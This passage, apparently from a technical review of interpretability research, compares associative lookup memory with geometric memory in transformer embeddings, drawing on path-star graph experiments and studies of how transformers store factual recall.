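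Other methods find similar units. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds low-dimensional parts of the QK space that correspond to semantic categories and to features that bind items together. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) also traces attention to low-dimensional features instead of whole tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds that some heads copy single tokens and others copy whole concepts, with little overlap between the two groups. Some of the strongest concept-copying heads in one model had copied tokens earlier in training, so certain heads may store lists of token pairs only temporarily.

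### Information in the embeddings themselves

Categories can only serve as units if the vectors for similar tokens have something in common, which already strains the premise of arbitrary keys. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, challenge it more fundamentally. They distinguish two ways in which a model could give a high score to token v after token u:

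associative memory: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric memory: Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In an associative memory, the embedding Φ(u) of each token u is arbitrary, and the matrix W is the sum of outer products Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all pairs in the training data. A geometric memory has no matrix between the embeddings, so the embeddings have to encode the associations. Embeddings of tokens that never occurred together can then also become similar if a chain of other tokens connects them.

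For example, suppose a model has to remember which items are neighbours in two chains, a–b–c and d–e–f. A geometric memory could use one dimension for each chain, with a value of 0.84 for the middle item and 0.59 for each end.

| Pair | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| a and b, neighbours | 1 | 0.50 |
| a and c, two steps apart | 0 | 0.35 |
| a and f, in different chains | 0 | 0 |

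The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. The geometric scores keep only the part of this matrix with positive eigenvalues. The part with negative eigenvalues would have cancelled the score of a and c exactly. Leaving it out makes recall less precise but adds the information that a and c belong to the same chain, which no single training example contained. It also gives each item a high score with itself, which a real network has to suppress in some other way.

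### A task that a lookup should fail

To find out which kind of memory a model uses, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead away from a root. In some training examples, the model is given a node and must output one of its neighbours, so that it memorises the whole graph. In others, it is given the node at the end of a path and must output the path from the root to that node. The test uses end nodes whose full paths were not in the training data.

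The difficult part is the first node after the root. With a pure lookup, the model would have to start at the end of the path and recall each preceding node in turn, back to the root, before producing any output. Training on the final answer alone doesn't reward getting only some of these steps right, so the time needed to find the right sequence should grow exponentially with the number of steps. With a geometric memory, all the nodes on a path can share a direction, and the model only has to choose the neighbour of the root most similar to the given end node.

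Transformers learned the task on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and paths of 6 to 10 steps, even when the path examples covered only 75 per cent of the ends and trained the models only on the first node. Accuracy on the remaining ends reached 100 per cent in some cases and was far above chance in the others. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded. But similar models fail even on tiny graphs when the graph is in the prompt instead of the weights.

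As expected, the embedding of a path's last node was closer to that of its own first node than to those of other paths' first nodes. Models that had only memorised neighbours had the same structure, so the task of finding paths did not create it. These models could later learn to find unseen paths.

Freezing the embeddings is the most useful control. On small graphs, a model with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer still memorised every pair of neighbours, so its architecture could store the pairs in a lookup. But models with frozen embeddings failed to learn the path task, which requires combining many steps. These results would be expected if a lookup is enough to recall single pairs but the path task depends on learned embeddings.

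### Why the geometry forms

An associative memory is also easier for gradient descent to learn than a geometric one. In wide models trained on small graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that an associative memory forms in 2 steps, while a geometric memory takes about 100. The associative memory forms early because the gradient has an outer-product form. Early weights are therefore limited evidence about a finished model. The close fit that Im and colleagues found at the start of Pythia's training is compatible with either kind of memory at the end.

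Other obvious explanations for the geometry also fail. The large models had enough space for an associative memory. Their embeddings had about 400 dimensions, which by the results of Nichani and colleagues allows roughly 160,000 associations, while a graph with 50,000 nodes requires about 100,000, counting both directions. The geometry also formed in wide models trained without weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of discouraging memorisation. Simplicity doesn't explain much either, since for sparse graphs such as these an associative memory is at most about twice as complex as the geometry, whether one counts bits or the size of the weights.

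Noroozizadeh and colleagues have not fully explained the cause, but they found a partial explanation in a simpler model. It has only an embedding matrix, which it reuses for the output, so it cannot hold an ordinary lookup. After training on neighbours alone, its embeddings lined up with a few leading eigenvectors of the graph, which describe the graph's large-scale shape. For a ring of nodes, the model used only 2 of its 100 dimensions. The transformers' embeddings were similar but less orderly, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that a transformer mixes the geometry with some associative memory.

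### Replies on behalf of the lookup

The most important limitation of these experiments is their purely symbolic data. The strongest results come from one type of graph and from small or medium-sized models trained from scratch. For the large graphs, the models also needed to see every pair of neighbours in both directions, whereas text usually presents a pair in one order. Language models have had mixed success with questions that require chaining two facts, though a strong geometric memory should make such questions easier. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that extending their findings to natural language is far from straightforward.

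A second problem is that the definitions of the two kinds of memory overlap. If W can be written as MᵀM, the associative score Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v) equals the dot product of MΦ(u) and MΦ(v), so the same scores can come from a matrix or from embeddings. Only the structure of the scores shows whether the memory contains more than its list of pairs. In a model with many layers, the vectors that enter one matrix are partly the output of earlier ones, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of memory in such a model.

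The lookup can also be exact when the embeddings are fixed, whereas the geometry is approximate and may link unrelated items. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the associative view is sufficient for unrelated facts, and the geometric view seems necessary only when facts depend on one another.

Induction is close to the first case, because the matching and output stores pair each token only with other vectors for the same token. No chain connects one pair to another, so the path-star results are not evidence against the circuit. They are more relevant to the global bigrams, which form a large connected network. A model without layers can store these bigrams only in its token and output embeddings.

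### Facts without a table of facts

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), the main response so far, extends the geometric view to factual recall. Bietti is a co-author, so it comes partly from the group that proposed the associative reading. The paper studies N subjects and R relations, where all relations share the same set of possible answers. It proves that a one-layer transformer can store all the facts in a number of dimensions proportional to R log N. Each subject's embedding contains the vectors of all its answers, and a small feed-forward layer selects the one that fits the relation. In the earlier example, Anna's embedding would contain the vectors for both Paris and Rome, and the feed-forward layer would only need to select the part that corresponds to "birthplace".

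This does not reduce the storage that facts need, because the embedding table now holds them. The experiments used 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, giving 65,536 facts, and each fact takes 12 bits to specify one of 4,096 answers. An embedding table with 128 dimensions contains 524,288 numbers, so it would need to hold about 1.5 bits per number.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained some models with learned subject embeddings and others with frozen ones. With 16 relations, learned embeddings gave perfect recall from 128 dimensions, but frozen ones required 512. With 8 relations, doubling the number of subjects raised the required dimension by a roughly constant amount when the embeddings were learned. When they were frozen, doubling the number of subjects doubled the required dimension if the feed-forward layer had a fixed width, and multiplied it by about 1.4 if the width grew with the dimension.

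They then tested where the facts were stored. After training, they froze the model, replaced all the facts with new random ones and calculated new subject embeddings that contained the new answers. The unchanged feed-forward layer gave many of the new answers correctly, which it could not have done if it had stored the original facts as pairs. In this model, the keys were not arbitrary and the pairs were not in the matrix.

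The two kinds of memory also make different mistakes when they have too few dimensions. In the models with learned embeddings, 78 to 84 per cent of wrong answers belonged to the right subject but another relation, such as Anna's workplace instead of her birthplace, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. In models of about equal accuracy, the share was 84 per cent with learned embeddings and 39 per cent with frozen ones. Measuring this share could become a useful test for language models because it requires no access to the weights, but nobody seems to have applied it to them yet.

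For pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. In five language models, Ravfogel and colleagues used a linear map to predict the output embedding of the answer from the vector at the last token of a subject's name. They scored the predictions by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually between halfway and four fifths of the way through the model. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia, the correct answer ranked first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always choosing the most common answer.

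A strong signal in the middle layers could have more than one source. If an early feed-forward layer stored facts as pairs, it would add the answer's vector to the residual stream, and the linear map would detect it there just as easily. Only the signal at the input embeddings must come from the embeddings themselves. For a name with several tokens, that signal depends only on the last token, so some of it may just reflect what a surname suggests about a person's nationality or language.
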